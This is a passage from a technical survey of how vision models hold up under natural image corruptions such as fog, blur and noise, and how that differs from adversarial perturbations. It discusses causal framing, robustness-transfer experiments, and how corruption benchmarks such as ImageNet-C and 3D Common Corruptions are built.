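The causal function predicts Y = X, and its mean squared error is 1 for any shift. With no shift, predicting 1.5X is better, with an error of 0.5, because X and H tend to be high together. With a shift of s, the error of 1.5X rises to 0.5 + s²/4, which exceeds 1 when the shift is more than about 1.4 in either direction. If the shift can't exceed a known limit m, the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error has a slope of 1 + 1/(2 + m²), which approaches the causal slope as m grows. A designer who knows the limit can therefore do better than the causal function, but one who underestimates it may do worse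 than the causal function. Thams and colleagues also warn that causal predictors can be too cautious when shifts are small.

This theory gives limited guidance for perception models. It recommends predicting the label Y from its direct causes, which in the graph of Drenkow and colleagues are the task and the entire image. A model that follows this advice can therefore use any pixel, including those in the background.

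The remaining task is to learn κ, the rule that connects images to labels. Training data can determine κ only for the kinds of images they contain. Christiansen and colleagues show that interventions within the range of the training inputs are much easier to handle than those beyond it, where the designer has to assume how the function continues, for example in a straight line. These assumptions have to be strong for nonlinear models, according to *Causality and Generalizability* (2021). The robustness guarantee for fog denser than any in the training set therefore depends mostly on an assumption about extrapolation.

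#### Learning to undo a corruption

A designer can also try to reverse the intervention and classify the restored image, instead of making the classifier stable. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, tested this on handwritten digits from MNIST. They altered each digit in one of ten ways: a shift by four pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of light and dark, or added noise. They then gave the altered digits to ten small networks, called experts, without labels showing which alteration had been applied.

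Every expert tried to restore every digit. Another network, which learned to distinguish clean digits from the experts' output, scored the attempts. Only the expert with the highest score trained further on that digit, so an expert that was slightly better at removing noise trained on more noisy digits and improved further. In seven of ten runs, each expert ended up reversing exactly one alteration. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean digits had 40% accuracy on the altered ones, but came close to 99% after the experts had restored the altered digits.

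The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, which they had never seen. But they had to start out copying their input unchanged. From random starting points, only one of ten runs gave arguably good results. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) criticises the method for not ensuring that the experts stay different, since the scoring network can't distinguish the alterations if all the experts produce the same output.

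The choice of alterations is a more serious limitation for natural corruptions. Nine of the ten, the shifts and the inversion, lose almost no information, so an exact inverse exists. Dense fog and darkness destroy information, and a network that fills in the missing stroke of a 5 or a 6 has to guess. Each training image also had only one alteration, whereas dusk produces several at once. Parascandolo and colleagues combined three experts to restore letters with three alterations, but they chose the experts themselves, knowing which alterations they had applied.

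### Sorting corruptions by source

Some recent work uses the word "causal" more loosely. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), on models that control robots, uses the do-notation for adding texture noise, warping or blocking patches to the finished image. The paper describes these as interventions on environmental factors, but in the graph above they are interventions on X, because they leave the light and the camera settings unchanged. *RobustVisRAG* (2026) treats image degradation as a hidden cause that acts on a model's internal features, so the effect occurs after the image is formed.

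Becker, Weiss and colleagues (*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, May 2026) use "causal" only for where a degradation comes from, and they explicitly exclude intervention analysis and structural causal models from its meaning. Their taxonomy extends the stages that Drenkow and colleagues proposed. It covers four sources of degradation (the environment, the sensor and optics, processing including compression, and data transfer through the system) and eleven visual effects, such as noise, blur and occlusion. Becker and colleagues combine sources and effects into twelve groups and assign 59 existing image-degradation functions to them.

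Recording a corruption's source separately from its appearance is useful because similar images may need different fixes. Becker and colleagues give the example of blur, which can come from a badly focused lens, movement during the exposure, or smoothing by the camera's software. But the taxonomy gives lens blur and motion blur the same source (sensor and optics) and the same effect (blur). An engineer choosing between a narrower aperture and a shorter exposure would need finer categories.

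In practice, the twelve groups are based more on appearance than on cause. Eleven correspond to one visual effect each, and the twelfth contains system failures. Where several causes contribute, Becker and colleagues assign the dominant one and describe this as a convention. The taxonomy therefore works well for organizing test results, but it can't be used to predict the effect of changing the exposure time.

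### Whether an unknown graph is a fatal problem

An obvious objection is that nobody knows the true causal graph. In the fog example, damp mornings might also leave condensation on the lens. If the graph omits the condensation, the analyst will blame fog for errors that a lens heater could have prevented. More images of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Drenkow and colleagues accept that a plausible graph can be hard to verify, and they tested their audits on simulated data because public image collections don't include the necessary records of camera settings.

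Their reply is that a graph is an explicit hypothesis, which other people can inspect and test. This is a good reason to draw a graph, but it doesn't show that the graph is correct. A stronger reply is that analysts who leave out the graph still make such assumptions. If they compare foggy with clear images and call the difference "the effect of fog", they assume that nothing else relevant differs between the images. The example shows that the resulting estimate can be wrong by 12 points.

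How serious the objection is also depends on what the analyst wants to know. Christiansen and colleagues need a model that reproduces the training data and the possible test distributions, which it can do even if some of its arrows point the wrong way. An engineer who wants to know which setting to change needs correct arrows, though small mistakes may be tolerable. In the simulated domains of the audit study, adding or deleting up to four arrows changed the estimated effects by less than one point on average, although every relevant variable was known.

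Engineers have good evidence for the causal arrows inside a camera because they designed the exposure control and can set it by hand, as Baek and colleagues did. The arrows between weather, time of day and traffic are much less certain, and researchers can't test them by setting the weather on a public road.

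## How natural corruptions differ from worst-case adversarial perturbations

Engineers who set the fog or exposure time by hand want to learn how that condition affects performance, and they can use the same setting to test any model. An attacker instead looks for a change that makes one particular model fail. This change, called an adversarial perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice.

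### Average loss and maximum loss

Let f be the model, ℓ the loss and (x, y) an image with its correct label. To measure robustness to natural corruptions, a tester chooses a distribution q of corruptions and calculates an expected loss:

average loss = E[ ℓ(f(c(x)), y) ]

Here E[ ] means the average over images and over corruptions c drawn from q. For adversarial perturbations, the tester chooses a limit r instead of a distribution:

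maximum loss = E[ max ℓ(f(x + η), y) ]

The maximum is taken over all changes η with norm ‖η‖ at most r, a set called a norm ball. The formula still averages over images, so "worst case" means the worst change to each image, not the worst image.

The norm measures the size of the change. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit on the maximum norm is 8/255, so each value can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

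Average loss and maximum loss can lead to very different judgements of a model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely noise patterns within the perturbation limit. One model misreads a certain road sign under 10 of them, and another misreads it under 500. If each error has a loss of 1, the average losses on this image are 0.01 and 0.5, but the maximum loss is 1 for both models.

A tester can estimate the average loss by drawing corruptions at random, but has to search for the maximum. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how each pixel affects the loss and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. PGD repeats this step, bringing the image back within the allowed limit whenever the total change exceeds it. A faster method, FGSM, takes a single step. Failing to find an error with such a search doesn't prove that none exists. Adversarial training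 runs the search during training and trains the model to label the altered images correctly.

### What makes a change adversarial

| | Natural corruption | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses it | Weather, hardware, processing, or a tester who imitates them | An attacker, or a tester who imitates one |
| Dependence on a model | None | Optimised to make a model fail |
| Where it enters the causal graph | Environment, sensor or renderer | Usually the finished image, but the environment for a physical patch |
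| Size | From negligible to severe | Usually within a small norm limit, except for patches |

Drenkow and colleagues describe digital attacks as interventions on the image X and patch attacks as interventions on the environment E. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker sticks on or near an object. In the causal graph it is a distractor, like the branch in front of the speed sign. We therefore can't distinguish attacks from natural corruptions by where they enter the graph. We can't distinguish them by size either, since a patch may cover much of a sign while slight sensor noise changes each pixel very little.

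Adversarial perturbations differ from natural corruptions in that they are optimised against a model. A sticker that a passer-by puts on a sign at random is an ordinary occlusion, but a sticker of the same size is adversarial if someone calculated its pattern to make a sign-recognition model fail.

An attacker doesn't need access to the model under attack. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) computed attacks on one network and used them against another. The second network kept 68% to 95% of its clean accuracy, depending on the attack, but at most 7% when the attacks were computed on it directly. The transferred attacks were weaker but still adversarial, because they had been optimised to fool a model of the same general kind.

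Some perturbations fall on the border between the two categories. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added regular wave patterns to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Some strong patterns, though not optimised for each image, lowered accuracy to under 10% while leaving the objects recognisable. Choosing such a pattern because models are sensitive to it is a simple attack, but similar stripes caused by electrical interference in a camera would be a natural corruption.

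### Why salt-and-pepper noise breaks norm limits

Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered values black or white. Drenkow and colleagues write it as x' = clip(x + η, 0, 1), where each entry of η is −1 with probability p, +1 with probability q, and 0 otherwise. Clipping keeps values between 0 and 1, so adding −1 always gives 0 and adding +1 always gives 1.

A mid-grey value of 0.5 changes by 0.5 in either direction, which is about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. One affected pixel therefore puts the image outside the norm ball, even though a person would hardly notice it.

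Raising the limit doesn't help, because if every pixel value may change by 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, and no model could give the right answer. Limiting the number of altered pixels would suit salt-and-pepper noise but not fog, which alters nearly every pixel. A norm limit works for attacks because it keeps the object recognisable, but many natural corruptions change the pixels a lot and still leave the object recognisable.

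### How errors in noise imply nearby adversarial errors

Despite these differences, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) found a close geometric link between adversarial errors and Gaussian noise, a corruption that adds an independent random amount with standard deviation s to every colour value.

Treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. Suppose that the boundary between correct and wrong answers is flat near a clean image and lies at distance d from it. Only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. The noise in that one direction has standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The model therefore errs whenever a single normally distributed number exceeds d, which has probability

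p = Φ(−d / s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so at a noise scale of 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 170 times as far from the image as the nearest error is. If an attacker spread the change of 0.23 evenly over the image, each value would move by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step.

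Random noise rarely reaches this error because almost all of its length is in directions that don't lead there, whereas an attacker can put the entire change in the one direction that does. The effect grows with image size. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Ford and colleagues calculate a typical noise length of only 5.54, while the distance to the error is still 0.23.

The formula also shows how hard it is to remove nearby errors. To move the nearest error out to a distance of 0.5, a designer would have to reduce the error rate in the same noise from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

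#### How well the flat boundary held

The calculation assumes that a neural network's boundary is flat, which it isn't, and that noise never changes the correct label. Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

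Most images were close to the predicted relationship, including for models trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts. The measured distances may be too large in general, because PGD can miss the closest error.

The fit was also looser for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" implied an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one with that label at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024. An estimate based on one type of mistake can miss a much closer one of another type. The relationship did not hold at all for an adversarially trained model of handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but did no better in noise.

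Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a model errs on a fraction p < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies are within a distance of −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. Neither result applies to fog, blur or compression, which don't behave like Gaussian noise.

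### Whether robustness transfers

If errors from natural corruptions and errors from adversarial perturbations are related, training against one might reduce the other. Experiments from 2019 to 2021 support this for noise and many kinds of blur, but not for fog or low contrast. These experiments used convolutional networks and are now historical evidence.

#### Training against each and testing on both

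Laugros and colleagues tested transfer in both directions. They took ImageNet photographs of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with 10,000 images per class, and trained several copies of a network called ResNet-18. One copy trained on ten common perturbations, including noise, blur, rotations and changes of colour. Others trained on adversarial images. The score is accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy, so 1 means no loss:

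| Test | Ordinary training | Ten common perturbations | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| PGD attack on the model itself | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| PGD attack from another network | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

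Training on common perturbations gave almost no protection against attacks. The weaker attacks from another network gave the same result as the direct attacks, so this wasn't merely because the direct attacks were too strong to reveal a small gain. Adversarial training left the mean score on common perturbations at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

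The results for individual perturbations don't support that conclusion. Adversarial training brought large gains on noise and blur, but losses on contrast, brightness and translation cancelled them out. The equal means also depend on the choice of tests. Laugros and colleagues deliberately kept only one type of noise and one of blur, because robustness to one type of noise or blur carried over to the others. ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four of blur. If noise counted three times and blur four times in the table, the mean would be 0.88 after PGD training and 0.83 after ordinary training, and the same experiment would seem to show that adversarial training helps.

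Ford and colleagues, however, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small adversarial perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Their noise reached a scale of 0.4, whereas Laugros and colleagues stopped increasing each perturbation once it became visually disturbing to people. The stronger noise may explain the difference in results, but neither group tested this.

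#### Low and high frequencies

Yin and colleagues suggested that the mixed results depend on which image frequencies each corruption changes. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up edges and fine texture. Noise changes the high frequencies far more than fog or a loss of contrast does, while blur removes high-frequency detail. If adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on fine detail, it should help with noise and blur but may hurt in fog.

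Their results on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, mostly fit this explanation. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised accuracy from 68% to 83% on shot noise (random variation in photon counts) and from 57% to 80% on glass blur. But it lowered accuracy from 90% to 73% on fog, from 95% to 87% on brightness changes, and from 96% to 87% on clean images.

Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error, which measures the error on each corruption relative to the ordinary model's, worsened from 100 to 108. On brightness, for instance, the error rate rose by only 8 percentage points, from 5% to 13%, but this more than doubled it.

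Yin and colleagues then tested the explanation directly by adding noise of a fixed total strength in different frequency ranges. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the models trained adversarially or on Gaussian noise. With high-frequency noise, those two models made far fewer errors than the ordinary one.

Another experiment showed that frequency does not explain everything. Training a model on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog in CIFAR-10-C, lowered its accuracy from 74% to 46% in the densest fog and from 96% to 91% in the lightest. If frequency were the full explanation, this training should have raised accuracy in fog.

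The frequencies of a corruption are not enough to predict which training will help. Yin and colleagues suggest that models can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in natural images. Another possible reason is that fog fades the object itself, which added noise does not imitate.

#### Adversarial training with a small radius

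The strength of the attacks used in training also affects accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that earlier comparisons used published models without adjusting the radius, the norm limit on perturbations during training. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with several radii. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% after ordinary training, 73.8% with the usual radius of 8/255, and 82.7% with a radius of 1/255. The smaller radius lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points.

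A larger radius protects better against strong attacks but lowers clean accuracy, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The model most resistant to attack is therefore not necessarily the best for natural corruptions. Fog and contrast remained exceptions, since performance on them fell with every method in this comparison.

The gain was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with larger pictures. Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7% with the maximum norm and to 48.4% with the Euclidean norm. Training with the maximum norm also had mixed effects on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It reduced the calibration error from 16.6% to 10.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but raised it from 10.0% to 12.4% on ImageNet-100. Success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on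 the larger images from car cameras or medical scanners.

Kireev and colleagues also examined why adversarial training can do better than training on random noise. Gaussian noise of a fixed scale puts almost every noisy copy at the same distance from the clean image, so the training doesn't control the model's behavior at shorter distances. A model trained only on noise with a scale of 0.05 had its lowest loss near that scale and a higher loss on cleaner images. Adversarial training searches for the worst point anywhere within the radius and did not have this problem.

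Kireev and colleagues largely fixed noise training by adding noise to only half of the training images. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than with adversarial training. On ImageNet-100, the method reached 55.2%. However, the comparison with adversarial training gives noise training an advantage, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

Finally, they replaced the pixel norm with an approximate perceptual distance, which compares images by the activations they produce in a network. The search perturbs these activations directly, even if no real image could produce them. Training this way reached 84.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 48.8% on corrupted ImageNet-100 images. Combining it with a version of AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of altered images and encourages consistent predictions, raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on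 CIFAR-10 and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100, but lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 88.4% to 87.1%. AugMix accounted for most of the total improvement, so adversarial training was more useful as a supplement to AugMix than as a replacement for it.

#### Recent work and a confusing use of terms

*AR2* (2025) still treats adversarial robustness as separate from robustness to corruptions such as noise, blur and weather. It tries to improve only corruption robustness, by aligning a network's attention on corrupted images with its attention on clean ones.

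The terms are also used less consistently now. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial training" to mean fine-tuning on images with common corruptions such as blur. Nobody optimises these corruptions against the model, so the results can't show whether resistance to attacks transfers to natural corruptions.

The same paper notes that developers build vision transformers, a newer type of network, into models that process language or control robots. The transfer results from 2019 to 2021 may not hold for these networks, which have a different architecture and are often trained on far more data than the 50,000 images that Laugros and colleagues used.

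### When each kind of test is useful

Worst-case testing is essential when someone has a motive to attack the model. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls robustness against adversarial exploitation fundamentally important because deep learning is now widely used in safety-critical applications. A model's average performance under random corruptions is a poor guide to its performance against an attacker, who can repeat any change that makes it fail.

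Worst-case evaluation can also make sense without an attacker. Engineers may not know how often a new vehicle will meet dense fog or a failing sensor, and they need those frequencies to calculate an expected loss. They can define a maximum loss using only a set of possible conditions. A low average loss may also be poor reassurance if one error can kill someone.

But this argument supports searching over realistic conditions, such as every fog density down to a visibility of 50 metres, more than searching over tiny pixel changes. A norm ball with a radius of 8/255 around an image contains almost no foggy versions of it. The adversarially trained model that Yin and colleagues tested was 17 points less accurate in fog than the ordinary one, a loss that a standard attack test would not reveal.

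Protecting a model against worst-case perturbations can also reduce its ordinary performance. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on robustness raised accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images. He also studies probabilistically robust learning, which balances average and worst-case performance.

The main argument for distribution-based testing when there is no attacker is that some errors will practically never occur by chance. Suppose the flat boundary in the example above is at a distance of 1 from an image, and the noise scale is still 0.1. An attack test with a Euclidean limit of 1 counts this image as a failure, but random noise would cause the error only about once in 10²³ images. A million cars, each recording 30 images a second continuously, would take more than 100 million years to record that many. Engineers would probably save more lives by spending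 money on making the model robust to fog than on removing this error.

Drenkow and colleagues argue that researchers should understand how models handle natural data before concentrating on attacks, because natural corruptions are more likely to occur. However, expected loss depends on the chosen distribution and can hide failures in rare conditions.

Tests with random corruptions can also help check defences against attackers. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that had appeared to work only because they obstructed the search for errors, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring that accuracy requires only a set of random draws, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is computationally very hard. A defence that is claimed to move errors farther away but does no better in noise is therefore suspect, although the digit model shows that this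 check can occasionally reject a real improvement.

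## How corrupted test images are made

Testers rarely have enough photographs of dense fog or faulty cameras, so they usually make their own test data. Some run software over ordinary photographs, some render or edit scenes, and some take new pictures in bad conditions. Software can produce millions of images with little effort but leaves out much of the physics that real photographs capture, though real photographs cover few conditions.

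### Fixed functions on finished images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 functions to the ImageNet validation photographs at each severity from 1 to 5. Each function returns an altered copy of the photograph, and the copy keeps the original label.

| Category | Corruptions | What they imitate |
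|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, random arrival of photons, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small picture, compression |

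The settings below are for images wider than 64 pixels and come from yamle, a software library that contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code.

**Shot noise.** The function scales each colour value x to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by c, the number of photons that represents full brightness. It then draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean cx, which describes counts of independent events, and divides the count by c. At severity 1, a mid-grey value corresponds to 30 photons on average and is typically off by 18%. At severity 5, it corresponds to 1.5 photons on average and is typically off by 82% before the function clips values above 1.

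**Defocus blur.** The function replaces each pixel's value with the average over a disc around that pixel. The disc covers about 29 pixels at severity 1 and 317 at severity 5.

**Fog.** The function first makes a cloud pattern P with values from 0 to 1. It starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between, using the average of their neighbours plus a random amount. It then calculates

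x' = (x + cP) × m / (m + c)

where c is the fog strength and m is the brightest value in the photograph. If m is 1, the contrast between neighbouring pixels shrinks to about 1 / (1 + c) of its original value.

| Severity | Photons at full brightness | Defocus radius, pixels | Fog strength c | Contrast left in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 2.5 | 29% |
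| 4 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 3.0 | 25% |

The fourth fog level is no stronger than the third. It only has a patchier cloud pattern.

These functions take only a photograph as input, so anyone can run them on a new dataset, but they have no information about the scene. The fog covers a near sign as heavily as a distant one, and the defocus blurs both equally. The shot noise has the right statistics, but the function adds it after the camera has adjusted colours and compressed the picture, while real photon noise enters before those steps. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so images in the noise set also have a little compression damage.

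Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions in ImageNet-C, and supplied four others for tuning models: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They also made ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable over sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. In one type of sequence, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time.

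Researchers can still tailor their methods to ImageNet-C without training on it, by using image alterations that resemble its corruptions. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance by representing each alteration as a point in a feature space. Models trained on alterations close to a test corruption tended to have lower error on that corruption. The extension ImageNet-C-bar therefore uses corruptions that lie far from those of ImageNet-C in this space. Several recent training methods did significantly worse on such corruptions, so ImageNet-C-bar is a good check on overfitting to the older benchmark. It is a poor guide to performance in road conditions, because a corruption can be unlike those in ImageNet-C and still never occur in a camera.

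### Using depth and 3D models

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, added scene geometry. Most of their 20 corruptions need a photograph and its depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel. Their fog follows the standard optical model:

I = R × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here R is the clear image, A is the colour of the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance, and β is the extinction coefficient. At a visibility of 80 metres, where β is about 0.0375 per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps 69% of its contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 15%, and one at 100 metres keeps 2%. ImageNet-C's strongest fog leaves about 25% of the contrast at every distance, which in this fog would be right only for objects about 37 metres away.

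For defocus, Kar and colleagues divide the scene into layers by depth, keep one layer sharp and blur the others according to their distance from it. For motion blur, they turn the photograph into a cloud of 3D points, move a virtual camera through it and combine the views along the way, so near objects smear more than distant ones. Moving the camera also exposes surfaces that the photograph did not show, and a separate network fills them in.

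Some corruptions require a 3D mesh, a model of all the surfaces in the scene. With the mesh, the rendering program Blender can add a lamp and calculate the resulting light and shadows, or move the camera until a plant hides part of a fridge.

Kar and colleagues applied 14 of the corruptions to 16,000 images at five severities, which gave about 1.1 million test images. Ordinary photographs have no depth map, so for ImageNet-3DCC, their version of ImageNet, they estimated depth with a neural network. On 1,280 images with known depth, a model's errors under corruptions made from estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors under corruptions made from true depth. Estimated depth is therefore usable, but mistakes in it will put fog or blur in the wrong places.

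They also compared 200 of their refocused images with versions made in After Effects, a commercial effects program. A model's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. But After Effects images are also synthetic, so the comparison doesn't test whether the refocused images match those from a real camera.

Kar and colleagues note a concern that results from fully computer-generated scenes, such as those in RobustCLEVR, may not generalise. Their method reduces this risk by starting from real photographs.

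The benchmarks based on ImageNet are still used. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests its training method on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNetV2-C. The last applies corruptions to a newer set of photographs.

### Applying several corruptions in causal order

Dusk causes blur and noise together, so some testers apply several corruptions to each image. For each clean image, they draw a value for every variable that has no parents in a causal graph, such as the amount of light. They then draw the exposure time given the light, and the severities of blur and noise given the exposure. Finally, they apply the corruption functions in the order the effects occur in a camera. Each corrupted image comes with a record of every value drawn. RobustCLEVR and the simulated domains of the causal audit both use this approach.

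The order of the corruptions affects the result. A lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 (severity 3 in yamle) should stay at 0.18 when combined with the mildest defocus blur. If the software adds the noise first, the blur averages it over 29 pixels and reduces its standard deviation to about 0.18 / √29, or 0.03. The image then has much less noise, although the corruptions and severities are the same. Becker and colleagues point out that testers can record the order even when one effect hides another.

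Applying corruptions in the correct order can't make the images fully realistic, because the clean photograph has already passed through a lens, a sensor and usually JPEG compression. Any added lens blur therefore comes after the original noise and compression. The results also depend on the causal graph. If an analyst guesses wrongly how exposure depends on light, the images will have blur and noise in unrealistic proportions.

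### Editing weather with generative models

A generative image editor alters a photograph to match an instruction such as "the same street in thick fog". It can add effects that simple functions omit, such as wet reflections on the road or headlamps switched on. It may also make unrequested changes. If it removes a pedestrian or changes a speed-limit sign from 50 to 60, the original label is wrong, and the test counts a correct answer as an error.

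Testers can find such changes by running a segmentation model on both pictures and comparing the objects it finds. But the segmentation model may miss a pedestrian because of the fog, just as the model under test may. A person then has to decide whether the pedestrian is gone or just hard to see. If testers discard every image on which the two segmentations disagree, they will probably discard many of the hardest valid images and overestimate robustness.

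Editing can also damage small details whatever change is requested, since many editors compress the picture and rebuild it. Testers can measure this damage by asking the editor to change nothing and checking how much the perception model's accuracy falls. An instruction such as "thick fog" also does not specify a visibility, so testers who need a severity scale have to measure the fog in the output or use the optical model instead.

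### Photographing real conditions

Baek and colleagues produced the 202,000 images of ImageNet-ES in a studio where a camera photographs pictures on a screen. In each light, the camera photographed each of 1,000 test pictures at the 27 manual settings and with five automatic exposures, which gave 64,000 test images. *Measurement Plasticity* reports that ImageNet-ES-Diverse, the later version with prints, has 192,000.

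Accuracy depends greatly on whether the camera photographs a screen or a print. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which introduced the second dataset, reports results for DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on 142 million images. Its accuracy was 93.6% on the original pictures, 74.5% on photos of the screen taken with automatic exposure, and 44.5% on photos of the prints taken the same way. A screen produces its own light, while a print depends on the light in the room, which probably explains much of the difference.

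These captures include the camera's real noise and processing, and the tester knows every setting. But a studio of this kind can't reproduce fog over a 100-metre road.

Driving datasets fill part of this gap. ACDC contains real street scenes recorded at night and in fog, rain and snow. They show the full effect of the weather, including wet roads and other drivers' headlamps. But they don't isolate its effect, and annotators have to label objects they can barely see.

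### LiDAR and multi-camera rigs

Many vehicles combine several cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that emits laser pulses and measures how long their reflections take to return. LiDAR produces a cloud of 3D points, so corruption functions written for pixels don't apply to it. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by Dong and colleagues, on 3D object detection in autonomous driving, as evidence that 3D perception models are also vulnerable to corruptions.

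Software can imitate fog in lidar data by weakening each reflection according to its distance and deleting the points that become too faint for the sensor to detect. The laser light crosses the fog twice, on its way to the object and back. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, then at a visibility of 80 metres a reflection from 50 metres away keeps only about 2% of its clear-air strength, while the same object keeps 15% of its contrast in a camera image.

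Raindrops and snowflakes reflect a lidar's laser, creating false points, mostly close to the vehicle. Software can add such points at random and delete the real points behind them. A simple version removes points independently of one another, whereas a dirty patch on the sensor's window removes all the points in a region. Even when the same number of points is missing, only the dirty patch may hide an entire pedestrian.

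Other faults affect the connections between sensors. Testers can imitate a lost frame by replacing it with a black image or repeating the previous one. At 90 km/h and ten frames per second, the car travels 2.5 metres between frames, so a repeated frame shows the view from 2.5 metres back. Testers can imitate a knocked camera by changing its recorded direction without changing the image. An error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, so the camera and the LiDAR may place the same car in different spots.

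Testers also need to decide which sensors each cause of corruption affects. Fog should have the same density for every camera and for the LiDAR, while mud may cover a single lens. Sampling the fog density separately for each sensor would give one camera an unrealistically clear view, and a model could rely on that camera.

### Whether the test images are valid

#### Whether people can recognise them

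Hendrycks and Dietterich say their corruptions range from "negligible to pulverizing", so some of the images may not contain enough information to be classified correctly. They cite experiments by Dodge and Karam in which people did better than networks on noisy and blurred images, so part of the accuracy lost at those levels is due to the network rather than missing information. To separate the two causes in a new benchmark, testers would have to show people the same corrupted images and count the people's errors at each severity.

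Corrupting an image for object detection can make the box that marks an object wrong, even when the object is still easy to see. Becker and colleagues note that elastic distortion moves parts of the image but leaves the boxes where they were, so some of the measured loss comes from misplaced boxes rather than from the detector.

#### Whether severity means anything physical

Becker and colleagues measured the severity steps on photographs from COCO, a dataset for object detection. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as pixels change more, and LPIPS, which rises as a neural network's internal description of the image changes more. These are some of their values for functions in the style of ImageNet-C, from severity 1 to 5:

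| Corruption | PSNR in decibels | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
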